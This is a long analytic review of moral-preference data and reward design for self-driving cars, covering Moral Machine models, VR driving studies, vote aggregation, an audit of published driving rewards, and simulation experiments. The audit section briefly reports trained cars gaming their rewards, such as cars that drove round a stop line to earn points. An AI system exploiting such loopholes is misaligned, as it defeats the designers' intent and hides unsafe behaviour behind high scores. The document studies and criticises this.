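Disagreement between people accounts for much of what these models cannot predict. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives each Moral Machine respondent a separate set of weights for features such as youth, sex and being a doctor. The model assumes that people in the same group, such as a country, tend to have similar weights, so it can use other people's answers to improve its estimate of one person's weights.

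The researchers randomly selected 10,000 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas, and tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 of them. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. It did better than both a model that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person in isolation.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American respondents took to answer. People were slower when the model gave the two outcomes similar scores, which suggests that the gap between scores is related to how hard the choice was. But people would also hesitate over options they cannot rank at all.

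Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) went further in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* and designed a system to make the decisions. They used 18.3 million comparisons to fit a separate set of values to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine users, then averaged the sets into one because a car in an emergency has no time to run a million models.

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged values gave the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. These figures measure agreement with a simulated vote, not accuracy at predicting people, because the voters were themselves models, each fitted to about 14 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues also ran a test with invented voters whose true values they knew. With 30 comparisons per voter, the group decision was right 84.3% of the time, and with 100 it was right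 92.4% of the time.

### Choosing from the driver's seat

People may behave differently at the wheel than they say they would in a survey. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. As the car approached two obstacles, one in each lane, the driver had to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Drivers had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others.

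A model with one value for each obstacle predicted 91.6% of the four-second choices and 80.8% of the one-second choices. A rival model with a separate number for every pair of obstacles, which does not assume a scale, did slightly worse (89.3% and 78.8%). Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that a one-dimensional scale adequately captures the decisions.

The comparison with the rival model is weak evidence that people's choices follow a single scale. There were 153 possible pairs but only 909 choices at each speed, or about six per pair. With so little data, the rival model will often fit chance results as if they were real preferences, so it could do worse even if people's choices did not follow a scale.

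The 91.6% accuracy also depends heavily on easy cases. A third model was right 91.2% of the time using one value for each of five categories: an empty lane, objects, animals, single people, and groups. It gives a child and an adult the same value, so most of its success comes from ranking people above animals and animals above objects. Few people would dispute that ranking, and it cannot help a car choose between two lanes with one person in each.

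Sütfeld and colleagues excluded three people because more than half of their choices were the opposite of what the model predicted. Adding their trials back without refitting the model lowers its accuracy in the four-second condition only to about 89% or 90%. But if these three people understood the task, they were the ones whose values the common scale did not fit.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar virtual car and put people in both lanes. Of 189 participants, only seven hit two people to save one, and 12 hit four people to save one. Participants also tended to spare younger people. They spared children even over kneeling adults, so the preference was not just due to children's smaller size.

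In other trials, saving a group meant driving onto the pavement and hitting one person there, or driving off a cliff. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that people sacrifice the person on the pavement or themselves once the group reaches a threshold size. Only 2.56% of the pavement choices and 5.2% of the cliff choices did not fit this pattern.

The thresholds varied greatly, however. About half the participants were consistently willing to drive off the cliff even when they could save very few people, while the best single threshold for everyone was between four and five people. Most participants therefore behaved as if they had a consistent exchange rate between their own life and other people's, but they did not share the same rate. (Some also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, so they may have been comparing injuries with their own death.)

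These results do not seem to be due to the use of virtual reality. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written questions about traffic dilemmas in two studies and found only minor differences in people's choices.

Time pressure matters more. When one lane was empty, Sütfeld's participants hit the obstacle in the other lane in 2.8% of trials with four seconds to decide, but in 12% with one second. The range of the fitted values was also half as wide with one second. Mistakes make people's choices less consistent, so a reward learned from hurried drivers would put the value of a person's life closer to that of an animal's, even if the drivers' own values hadn't changed.

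*Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* cites two other studies in which only 43% and 43.75% of people made the utilitarian choice. People in the first study had about two seconds to respond. The drivers may not have taken in the scene, or may have reacted by reflex, such as by turning right. Choices made under such pressure are poor evidence of people's considered judgements.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

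The virtual-reality data includes a circle. In the model of pairs for the four-second trials, the goat came above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No single scale can reproduce this, but it may well be an accident, because there were only about six choices per pair. If people valued all three animals equally, each comparison would be a coin toss. Two of the eight possible sets of results form a circle, so a circle would appear a quarter of the time.

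A group can also produce a circle when none of its members does. Suppose three people rank the three actions in the earlier example with the two pedestrians, the cyclist and the barrier:

- Ana prefers the barrier, then the cyclist, then the lane.
- Ben prefers the cyclist, then the lane, then the barrier.
- Cara prefers the lane, then the barrier, then the cyclist.

Two of the three people prefer the barrier to the cyclist, two prefer the cyclist to the lane, and two prefer the lane to the barrier. To show that individuals are inconsistent, researchers would have to give the same person all three comparisons, preferably more than once.

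Some people may hold principles that lead to circular rankings. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 participants and found widespread support for the intuitions behind limited aggregation. This principle produces a circular ranking when broken wrists, lost legs and a death are compared in pairs. The finding counts against a simple sum of harms, but it doesn't show that people make circular choices about driving. The principle also has little effect in the many driving dilemmas where every option risks death.

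### When the question changes the answer

Philosophers often compare diverting the trolley in the original trolley problem with pushing a person off a footbridge into its path to save the same number of people. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the person, although the number of deaths is the same. A scale that counts only deaths cannot explain this difference, but a scale can explain it by adding a penalty for using a person as a means of saving others.

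A deeper problem is that answers can depend on how the questions are ordered and grouped. Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, found that when people see the diverting and pushing cases together, they often judge them more alike, mainly because more people reject diverting the trolley as well. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, also found that people are more consistent when they consider the two cases together. If answers shift with a survey's layout, a reward fitted to them partly reflects that layout. Kelman and Kreps also found that the intuition in favour of diverting was weaker and easier to revise than the one against pushing. A single vote per person would not record this difference.

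People also answer differently as citizens and as customers. Bonnefon and colleagues based their 2016 study on six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, according to *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition. Respondents approved of cars that endanger fewer lives but preferred to buy one that would protect its occupants. The two answers are consistent, since someone can approve of a tax and still prefer not to pay it. But a reward trained on "Which car behaved better?" may differ from one trained on "Which car would you buy?", and designers cannot determine from the data which question to ask.

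*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* examined the effect of perspective in seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions from people in the United States and Denmark. According to the summary in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who imagined themselves as the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. Even so, most people who took the passenger's perspective still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

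Most of these studies describe outcomes as certain, whereas a real car must compare probabilities. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

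That effect fits a single scale, since a scale of expected harm predicts it. If each of the five pedestrians has a 10% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, so saving them makes sense on that scale if the driver's risk is 40% but not if it is 60%. A stricter test would divide every risk by 100. The pedestrians' expected deaths would fall to 0.005 and the driver's to 0.004 or 0.006, so each choice should stay the same. People who changed their minds would violate the independence axiom, which any expected reward has to satisfy.

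### What a learned reward does with disagreement

When designers pool everyone's answers and fit one reward to them, the result can be an action that most people reject. Suppose 60 of 100 raters count every death equally and the other 40 give a passenger's death three times the weight of anyone else's. In the recurring example, the first group's penalties are 0.3 for the barrier, 0.5 for the cyclist and 0.8 for staying in the lane. The second group's are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Every rater is perfectly consistent and compares every pair of actions once:

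| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Barrier or cyclist | 60 for the barrier, 40 for the cyclist |
| Barrier or staying in lane | 60 for the barrier, 40 for staying in lane |
| Cyclist or staying in lane | 100 for the cyclist, 0 for staying in lane |

Sixty raters choose the barrier first, and raters prefer it to each alternative by 60 to 40. But in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers, the cyclist scores about 1.55, the barrier 1.24 and staying in lane 0, so a car that maximises this reward hits the cyclist.

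This happens because the fitted scores have to reproduce each action's total wins. The cyclist wins 140 comparisons, the barrier 120, and staying in lane 40. Ranking options by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that here would give two points for each rater's first choice, one for their second and none for their last. The cyclist comes first because nobody ranks it last, while 40 raters rank the barrier last.

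*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for facts that affect people's answers but are missing from the training data, such as which group a rater belongs to. It shows that ordinary preference learning combines the answers by a Borda count. The result here also depends on the survey including the option of staying in the lane, which is nobody's first choice. Without that option, the barrier would have won by 60 to 40.

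Noothigattu and colleagues give a similar example, in which removing two losing options changes the winner of a Borda count. They prove that this cannot happen once a single scale of the kind they use replaces the voters' separate rankings. Their system is consistent only because that scale leaves out the voters' disagreements.

Averaging the raters' weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, would also send the car into the cyclist. The average weight on a passenger's death is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and the car hits the cyclist instead of the barrier when this weight is above about 1.67. In this example, both methods send the car into the cyclist whenever the second group makes up more than a third of the raters.

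If the second group makes up 30%, the average weight is 1.6 and the car hits the barrier in every emergency of this kind, never doing what the minority prefers. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how averaging affects minorities. The car could instead draw lots, following each group's preference in proportion to the group's size, but drawing lots scores highest under a single reward only if a bonus is added, as in the case of the two cyclists.

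A further difficulty is that Noothigattu and colleagues' method gives larger values to people whose answers follow a clear pattern than to people who answer less predictably. The more predictable people then have more influence on the average, even if the others care just as much.

Designers can record the disagreement by fitting a separate reward to each group, or by estimating a range of scores for each action. A wide range would show that an action with a middling average score is controversial. But if the car runs on reward optimisation alone, somebody still has to reduce the range to a single number, and the raters' answers do not determine how.

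### From describing choices to making them

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said the Moral Machine's original purpose was purely descriptive. He and others then joined Noothigattu in proposing that cars could use the Moral Machine's data to make decisions. They meant this as a last resort, for emergencies that the car has no technical way to avoid and where the law does not settle what to do.

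*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* also questions using such dilemmas to test whether a machine acts ethically. Even if a car agrees with the survey 95% of the time, further evidence is needed to show that the people who answered it were right. In another of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, participants saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs. A reward that reproduced this preference would breach the German ban on distinctions based on personal features.

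Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one. It also points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of a survey is itself an ethical choice. If designers leave out race because they expect some answers to be prejudiced, they are already correcting public opinion by some other standard.

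Someone who thinks people's considered judgements should decide could still want better evidence than the Moral Machine provides. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that its users may be poorly informed or may not think for long. Several of these researchers later worked on a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted, and many compared as many as 100 pairs of options. The fitted models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. People can evidently apply a stable scale to decisions they know well, although none of these voters had to decide who would die.

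## What audits of published driving rewards have found

Engineers usually write driving rewards by hand, and other researchers can check them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues examined reward functions rather than the cars trained on them, so better training would not remove most of the faults they found.

In "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving", Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen were all the papers they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and six came from respected venues that specialise more in self-driving cars. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out. These are research papers, so the results may not apply to the rewards companies use in commercial cars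 today.

### Eight checks

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Rewards or papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of for its results | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Wrong order | A clearly worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 |
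| 3. Accepted risk | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained cars behave badly because it earns points | No count, one example |
| 5. Missing attributes | Something that matters has no effect on the score | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The same result counts twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | 8 of the 8 whose designers described the process |
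| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details that affect the score | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping gives a car points for behaviour that usually leads to good driving, because a program learns faster from frequent hints than from one reward at the end of the trip. But the hints can be wrong. One reward deducted points for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Another deducted points for having the turn signal on. Researchers know how to add hints that are guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but none of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely mentioned this guarantee.

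A reward is misspecified if the behaviour that scores highest is not what its designers want. In 2018, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car for a racing game with a reward that fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track. Racing drivers cut across bends to go faster, but the researchers acknowledged that their car always tried to stay in the middle. More training would not have fixed this, because the car earned points for staying there. The Tartu cars that drove round the stop line exploited a more dangerous loophole. Researchers can confirm a loophole by checking whether the same drive scores lower without the unwanted behaviour.

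A reward can weigh harms wrongly if it leaves out an attribute or includes redundant ones. A reward with no term for passengers' comfort gives a smooth ride and a violent one the same score. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice but an injury to a pedestrian only once.

Designing a reward by trial and error makes it hard to tell a bad reward from bad training. If a car brakes late because its training was too short, and the designers respond by raising the collision penalty, the new weights may suit only that amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which would mean using the weights in untested conditions. Five of the eight papers with shaped rewards did not report the total reward their cars earned, so readers cannot easily tell whether the reward or poor optimisation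 caused a collision.

### How much crash risk a reward accepts

The second check compares two drives. In one, the car drives well for half the trip and then crashes. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven was for the racing game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.)

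The usual cause is a reward that keeps giving the car points for moving. In 2019, Chen and colleagues used one that gave about 5 points every tenth of a second at the ideal speed of 18 km/h and deducted 10 points for a collision. A car could therefore regain the points lost in a crash with about a fifth of a second of driving at that speed.

The third check calculates how likely a crash has to be before staying parked scores higher than driving. By the continuity axiom, some gamble between crashing and arriving is exactly as good as staying parked. Let G be the total reward for a drive and q the probability of a crash. The gamble is as good as staying parked when

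(1 − q) × G(arrive) + q × G(crash) = G(parked)

Solving for q gives

q = [G(arrive) − G(parked)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross junctions. It gained 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which never sets off runs out of time after 20. The totals are then:

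- arriving: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1

The break-even crash probability, q, is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%, so crossing scores higher than staying put unless about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one crash for every 110 metres of driving.

The time limit affects this result too. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions where something blocked the car's view. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, staying put scores −3, and q rises to 3.8/10.9, or 35%. The longer limit doubles the risk worth taking under the reward at the junctions where the car can see least, although the penalty for a collision is the same. Details such as the time limit and the length of a time step therefore matter, and nine of the ten papers left out such details.

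The strictest of the nine rewards, published by Cai and colleagues in 2019, deducted at least 500 points for a collision and about 2,300 for one at walking pace. But a car that stayed parked until time ran out lost 120 points, so driving could score as well as parking even if 3.8% of trips ended in a crash, or about one crash per kilometre. According to Knox and colleagues, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

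This comparison with human drivers is rough. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police and cover all kinds of roads, whereas the test drives were short trips through difficult places. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, which nearly all the teams used in training. Applying the junction reward's discount factor of 0.99 makes little difference, lowering q from 16.5% to about 13%. These limitations are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

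A more important limitation is that the check compares driving only with not driving. In the junction example, a careful crossing that never ends in a crash scores close to 0.8, while a crossing that ends in a crash 10% of the time averages about −0.3, so a well-trained car would cross carefully if it could. The accepted risk matters when no careful option is available, as in thick fog, when a sensible person might decide not to drive.

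### Applying the check to a reward from 2025

The reward that Li and Okhrin published in 2025 gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Suppose a parked car scores 0, and a car that sets off either arrives or hits a pedestrian. Setting off scores higher as long as

25 × (1 − q) − 15q > 0, which means q < 25/40

The reward therefore favours driving until the chance of hitting a pedestrian exceeds 62.5%. The limit for hitting another vehicle is 25/35, or about 71%.

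The calculation leaves out discounting, the separate ethical cost, and the smaller terms for speed, progress and smoothness. The speed and progress terms reward the car for moving, so including the smaller terms would probably raise the limits.

The same weights also affect what the car does in an emergency. Suppose it will certainly hit another vehicle unless it swerves towards a pedestrian, whom it would hit with probability b. If it misses the pedestrian, it completes the trip. Staying on course scores −10 and swerving scores 25 − 40b on average, so swerving scores higher until b reaches 87.5%. Swerving scores this well because the car still receives 25 points if it arrives. The penalty for hitting a vehicle doesn't depend on speed, so these weights favour an 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian over the certainty of denting another car's bumper.

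These figures come from testing the reward's weights, not the trained car. Li and Okhrin also set a limit on a separate measure of danger to people. In simulation, the car trained with that limit put other road users at much less risk than a car trained on this reward alone.

The 2026 Tartu reward makes the collision penalty depend on speed, which is an improvement. But under the waypoint and collision terms alone, a car that hits a vehicle at 36 km/h halfway along a 20-waypoint route earns 2.5 points for progress and loses 2 for the collision. It still scores half a point more than a parked car, so the reward fails the second check on longer routes.

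These two rewards are too few to amount to a new audit, and the field as a whole may have improved more than they suggest. But the 2025 survey of motion planning found that designers still typically use a weighted sum.

### Taking the numbers from models

Designers could also take the numbers in a reward from models that experts already use. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, compared such rewards with ones set by hand. Their 90 experiments, on grids of 20 by 20 squares, were about drones rather than driving. The drones had three tasks: taking aid to a disaster area, crossing a game reserve without scaring the animals, and carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. Each task had five grids, and on each grid the researchers tested five hand-set rewards and one based on a model.

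In the defibrillator task, the model estimates the patient's chance of survival after t minutes as 0.549 × t^(−0.584). That gives 55% after one minute and 37% after two, but 15% after nine and 14% after ten. The second minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by about 18 percentage points and the tenth by only about one, whereas a flat penalty per minute would count both minutes equally.

Even so, the best hand-set reward, which deducted a point for every square the drone crossed, did as well as the model. Both rewards are highest for the shortest route when speed is all that matters. The curve would matter if the drone had to weigh the delay against another harm.

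The model did much better in the game reserve, where the drone disturbed no wildlife on any of the five grids. With hand-set rewards, the drone often scared animals despite the penalties. In the disaster task, the model-based reward relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward on four of the five grids, though on some grids the best hand-set reward relieved even more.

Rigley and colleagues conclude that modelled rewards are more consistent than hand-set ones. Their evidence is limited because one programmer set all the hand-set rewards, and because they measured success largely with the same models that supplied the modelled rewards. This gives an advantage to a drone trained to raise a model's estimate of survival, because it is also tested on that estimate.

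They also cite Booth and colleagues (2023) as finding that experts needed four attempts on average to design a good reward by hand for a simple 4-by-4 grid. They say the driving rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit deduct between 10 and 1,000 points for a collision, but the audit lists a wider range. The original reward for the CARLA simulator deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage and added one point for every metre of progress.

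The size of a penalty means little without the rest of the reward. Chen et al. and Isele et al. both deducted 10 points for a collision, but a crash scores higher than staying parked under the first reward and not under the second.

Models can provide some of the numbers a driving reward needs. Li and Okhrin estimate harm with an empirical formula, although they still choose by hand how to combine the risks into a single number. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. US government agencies already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death, which the Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million per life in 2020. Under a reward using that figure, a $20 trip would be worthwhile only if the chance of killing someone were no more than about one in 580,000. This is far stricter than the rewards in the audit, but a value meant for public safety decisions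 does not determine how much danger a passenger may impose on a cyclist for a $20 trip.

### Can designers repair these rewards?

Some of the faults are easy to correct on paper. In the junction example, a collision penalty of C points gives q = 1.8/(0.9 + C). The audit's figures imply that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres, or once every 100,000 crossings of 20 metres. To require the car to be at least that safe, the designers would have to raise C from 10 to about 180,000.

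Training with such a penalty is harder. A policy that crashes on half its crossings early in training would average about −90,000 points, compared with −1 for staying put, so it would soon learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its proper value as the driving improves. A lenient reward may therefore help early in training, but that does not justify keeping it as the final standard.

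Other faults have no obvious correction. If a car is rewarded for the share of the route it completes, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. Breaking the law is also hard to score because the penalties include fines, lost time and prison, which have no common unit.

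The audit is strong evidence that hand-written driving rewards were often badly specified, but it does not show that a good one is impossible. A reward could also pass all eight checks and still not be ethical. The second check works because almost everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one. When people disagree about which of two outcomes is worse, as they often do about driving dilemmas, the check cannot show that a reward ranks them wrongly.

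## Simulation experiments on driving dilemmas

The audits examined rewards on paper. Researchers have to use simulations to see how a car trained on a reward acts in a driving dilemma, because nobody can stage such emergencies with real people. Few such experiments exist, and most use worlds far simpler than a street. Each starts with a reward for some ordinary task and adds moral judgements from another source, such as people's comparisons, records of behaviour or a language model.

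### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice and colleagues published the Ethical Decision Head in August 2026. It takes over from a car's normal software when braking cannot prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay in lane, swerve left or swerve right.

Mbrice and colleagues used a set of written rules, called a codebook, to prepare 200 scenarios and determine which action each moral theory requires. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. They trained the policy on 160 scenarios and kept the other 40 for testing. Each scenario ends after the policy makes a single choice. The paper illustrates one scenario with a picture from the CARLA simulator, but none of the scenarios were run in it.

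The codebook's utilitarian answer is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians, which is swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying in lane in 60 and swerving right in 40. Its Kantian answer is to stay in lane in every scenario.

The reward combines a learned part, weighted 0.7, with a hand-written safety part, weighted 0.3. For the learned part, Mbrice and colleagues fitted a reward network to the judgements of two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory. The two people compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate.

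After two million training decisions with this reward, the policy's choices matched the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues then removed the human comparisons and trained the policy directly on the environment reward, which the designers had written. With that reward, the match rate peaked at 90.3%.

They conclude that the raters made the policy less utilitarian. They report that it chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties in about half the scenarios, because the raters had responded well to self-sacrifice. In their view, the policy learned the ethics people practise rather than a philosophical definition of ethics.

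### Did the policy learn the raters' ethics?

The policy never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of them, so it could have scored at most 50%. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% without using any information about the scenario.

The 42.5% is 17 of the 40 test scenarios. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 29% to 58%, which includes the figures for always swerving left (50%) and for choosing at random (33%).

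The policy may still have learned a good deal about the other two actions. Suppose the test scenarios had the same mix as the full set, so that the utilitarian choice was to swerve left in 20, stay in lane in 12 and swerve right in 8. All 17 correct choices must then come from the last two groups, so the policy chose correctly in 17 of those 20 scenarios, or 85%. At most 12 of the 17 can be cases of staying in lane, so it correctly swerved right in at least five of eight scenarios. A policy that mostly minimised casualties but had stopped using one of its three actions would produce these results.

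The policy never swerved left, which counts against the psychological explanation that Mbrice and colleagues propose. They attribute the policy's choices partly to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing. Omission bias would discourage swerving right as well as left. The scenarios may have put different people or obstacles on the two sides. Researchers could check this by swapping left and right in every scenario and retesting the same policy. If it still never swerved left, the cause would almost certainly be technical.

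Self-sacrifice does not explain the low score either. Mbrice and colleagues describe the utilitarian standard as minimising total casualties, but their utilitarian answer counts only pedestrians, so a policy that spares pedestrians by endangering the car's passengers agrees with that answer. Self-sacrifice could lower the score only when it failed to minimise injuries to pedestrians.

The paper itself contains a competing explanation. In one of its graphs, the learned reward levels off while the policy's true utilitarian score keeps falling. The caption attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the reward network had fitted chance features of the raters' answers. If so, the policy learned neither utilitarianism nor the raters' ethics. According to the main text, however, the self-sacrificing behaviour is not an artefact of model failure.

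Overfitting is plausible because there was so little data. The reward network was updated only once every 50 rounds of training, each time from 32 comparisons. If a round means one batch of 2,048 decisions, two million decisions allow about 20 updates and at most about 640 comparisons. Mbrice and colleagues originally updated the network every 10 rounds, but changed this to reduce overfitting.

The best test of their conclusion would be to hold back some of the raters' comparisons and check whether the learned reward predicts them. Nobody asked the raters which action injured the fewest pedestrians, so a reward that captured their views perfectly might still agree with the utilitarian answer only 42.5% of the time. The paper neither runs this test nor reports how often the raters preferred each action, so readers cannot tell an unusual moral preference from a fault in training. Even a clear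 result would apply only to two people, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the direct training shows

Training on the environment reward did produce a policy that swerved left when it should. The policy network could therefore learn the action, so the problem lay in the comparisons or in the network fitted to them.

The 90.3% figure is harder to interpret. It does not correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 40, 160 or 200. For example, 36 out of 40 is 90% and 37 is 92.5%. The figure may be an average taken during training, and it is the policy's highest result, whereas the 42.5% is a test result. A gap this large would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but it might not be exactly 48 percentage points.

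Mbrice and colleagues do not give a formula for the environment reward. If it penalises injuries to pedestrians, as the result suggests, it already encodes the utilitarian judgement. The policy also receives the number of pedestrians in each direction, so it only has to learn to choose the smallest of three numbers, which a one-line program could do without training.

We should expect high agreement in these conditions, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) simulated underwater robots that had to decide whether to repair an oil leak without knowing what their partner would do. Standard learning programs likewise settled on the choice with the highest expected payoff.

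The policy also learned the Kantian answer reliably, but a program that ignores the scenario and always stays in lane would score 100%. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and use the Kantian condition only to check that their training software works. That check would still miss a fault that affects only left swerves, because the task never requires one.

### Learning from what people normally do

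Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to teach a program ethics without writing ethical rewards or asking people for moral judgements. They assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve, so the program could learn from records of everyday behaviour.

Their simulated car drives on a five-lane road, faster than all the other traffic. The original reward deducts 20 points for an action that may cause a collision and adds half a point for driving straight. Wu and Lin then add a term, which they call ethics shaping, that compares the car's behaviour with the human records:

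- If people almost never take an action, and the car is more likely to take it than they are, the action loses points.
- If people usually take an action, and the car is less likely to take it than they are, the action gains points.
- Otherwise, the original reward stays the same.

The number of points depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that in some situation people drive straight on 90% of the time, move left 8% of the time and move right 2% of the time. The car's probabilities are 30%, 10% and 60%. The divergence is

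0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.08) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.02) ≈ 1.73

Moving right then loses 1.73 points times a weight the designers choose, and driving straight on gains 1.73 points times another weight. As the car's behaviour becomes more like people's, the divergence falls towards zero and the original reward again determines what the car learns.

In one task, injured cats lie on the road. In another, elderly people with dementia are trapped in traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their position. Neither the cats nor the elderly people affect the original reward. On average over 150 training runs, ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats hit without significantly changing the number of collisions. It also greatly increased rescues, again with little difference in collisions. However, the car scored slightly lower on the original reward because it changed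 lanes more often.

However, Wu and Lin generated the records of human behaviour with a program that moved partly at random and followed ethical rules they had written. In the task with the cats, the rules put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions with cars. The German Ethics Commission's rules require the opposite priority, because collisions endanger human life. The method cannot detect such a mistake, because it treats whatever is in the records as ethical. The trained car did not collide more often, probably because the original penalty for collisions still applied.

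Real records of human driving would cause a different problem, because the method treats common actions as right and rare ones as wrong. It would favour speeding and driving too close to the car in front, and penalise steering into a barrier, even though that may be the right action when the alternative is to hit two pedestrians. Driving dilemmas are also rare, so human records contain little information about the situations where a car would need it most.

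### Moral feedback from a language model

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, adapted the rescue task and used a language model to judge the car's actions. Their system, AMULED, trains in two stages. In the first, the car learns to avoid collisions from an ordinary reward. In the second, it trains on a new one:

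R = moral score − λ × distance from the first policy

The distance is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets how strongly the reward penalises the car for driving differently from how it learned to in the first stage.

The moral score comes from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model. The researchers describe the situation to it in words and prompt it to answer as a follower of each of five ethical approaches: consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. Each answer assigns probabilities to steering left, steering right and driving straight. A formula then combines the five answers into one score for each action.

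Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED with a hand-written reward that added 400 points for each person rescued and 20 for each step without a lane change. The car with the hand-written reward rescued the most people, but it changed lanes excessively and had many collisions. A third car, trained on simulated human feedback, rescued about 10 people on average and had about 4 collisions. AMULED ranked between the other two in rescues and balanced rescues against collisions better than either.

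The comparison tested only one set of weights, so it does not show that hand-written rewards work worse in general. In a simpler task, where a robot had to fetch milk without waking sleeping babies, the hand-written reward did better than AMULED.

AMULED's car also collided more often after the second stage than before it. This may be because the second reward has no direct penalty for collisions. It discourages them only through the distance term and any assessment the language model makes of collisions.

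The formula that combines the five answers comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a source that disagrees with the others. If four approaches assign the same probabilities and the fifth assigns different ones, the fifth is on average four times as far from the others as each of the four is. It therefore gets a quarter of the weight that each of them gets, or about 6% of the total instead of an equal share of 20%, before a further adjustment for uncertainty.

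This makes sense for sensors, because one that disagrees with four others is probably faulty. But a moral theory may be correct even if four others conflict with it, and even if it isn't, the people who hold it may be entitled to a proportional say.

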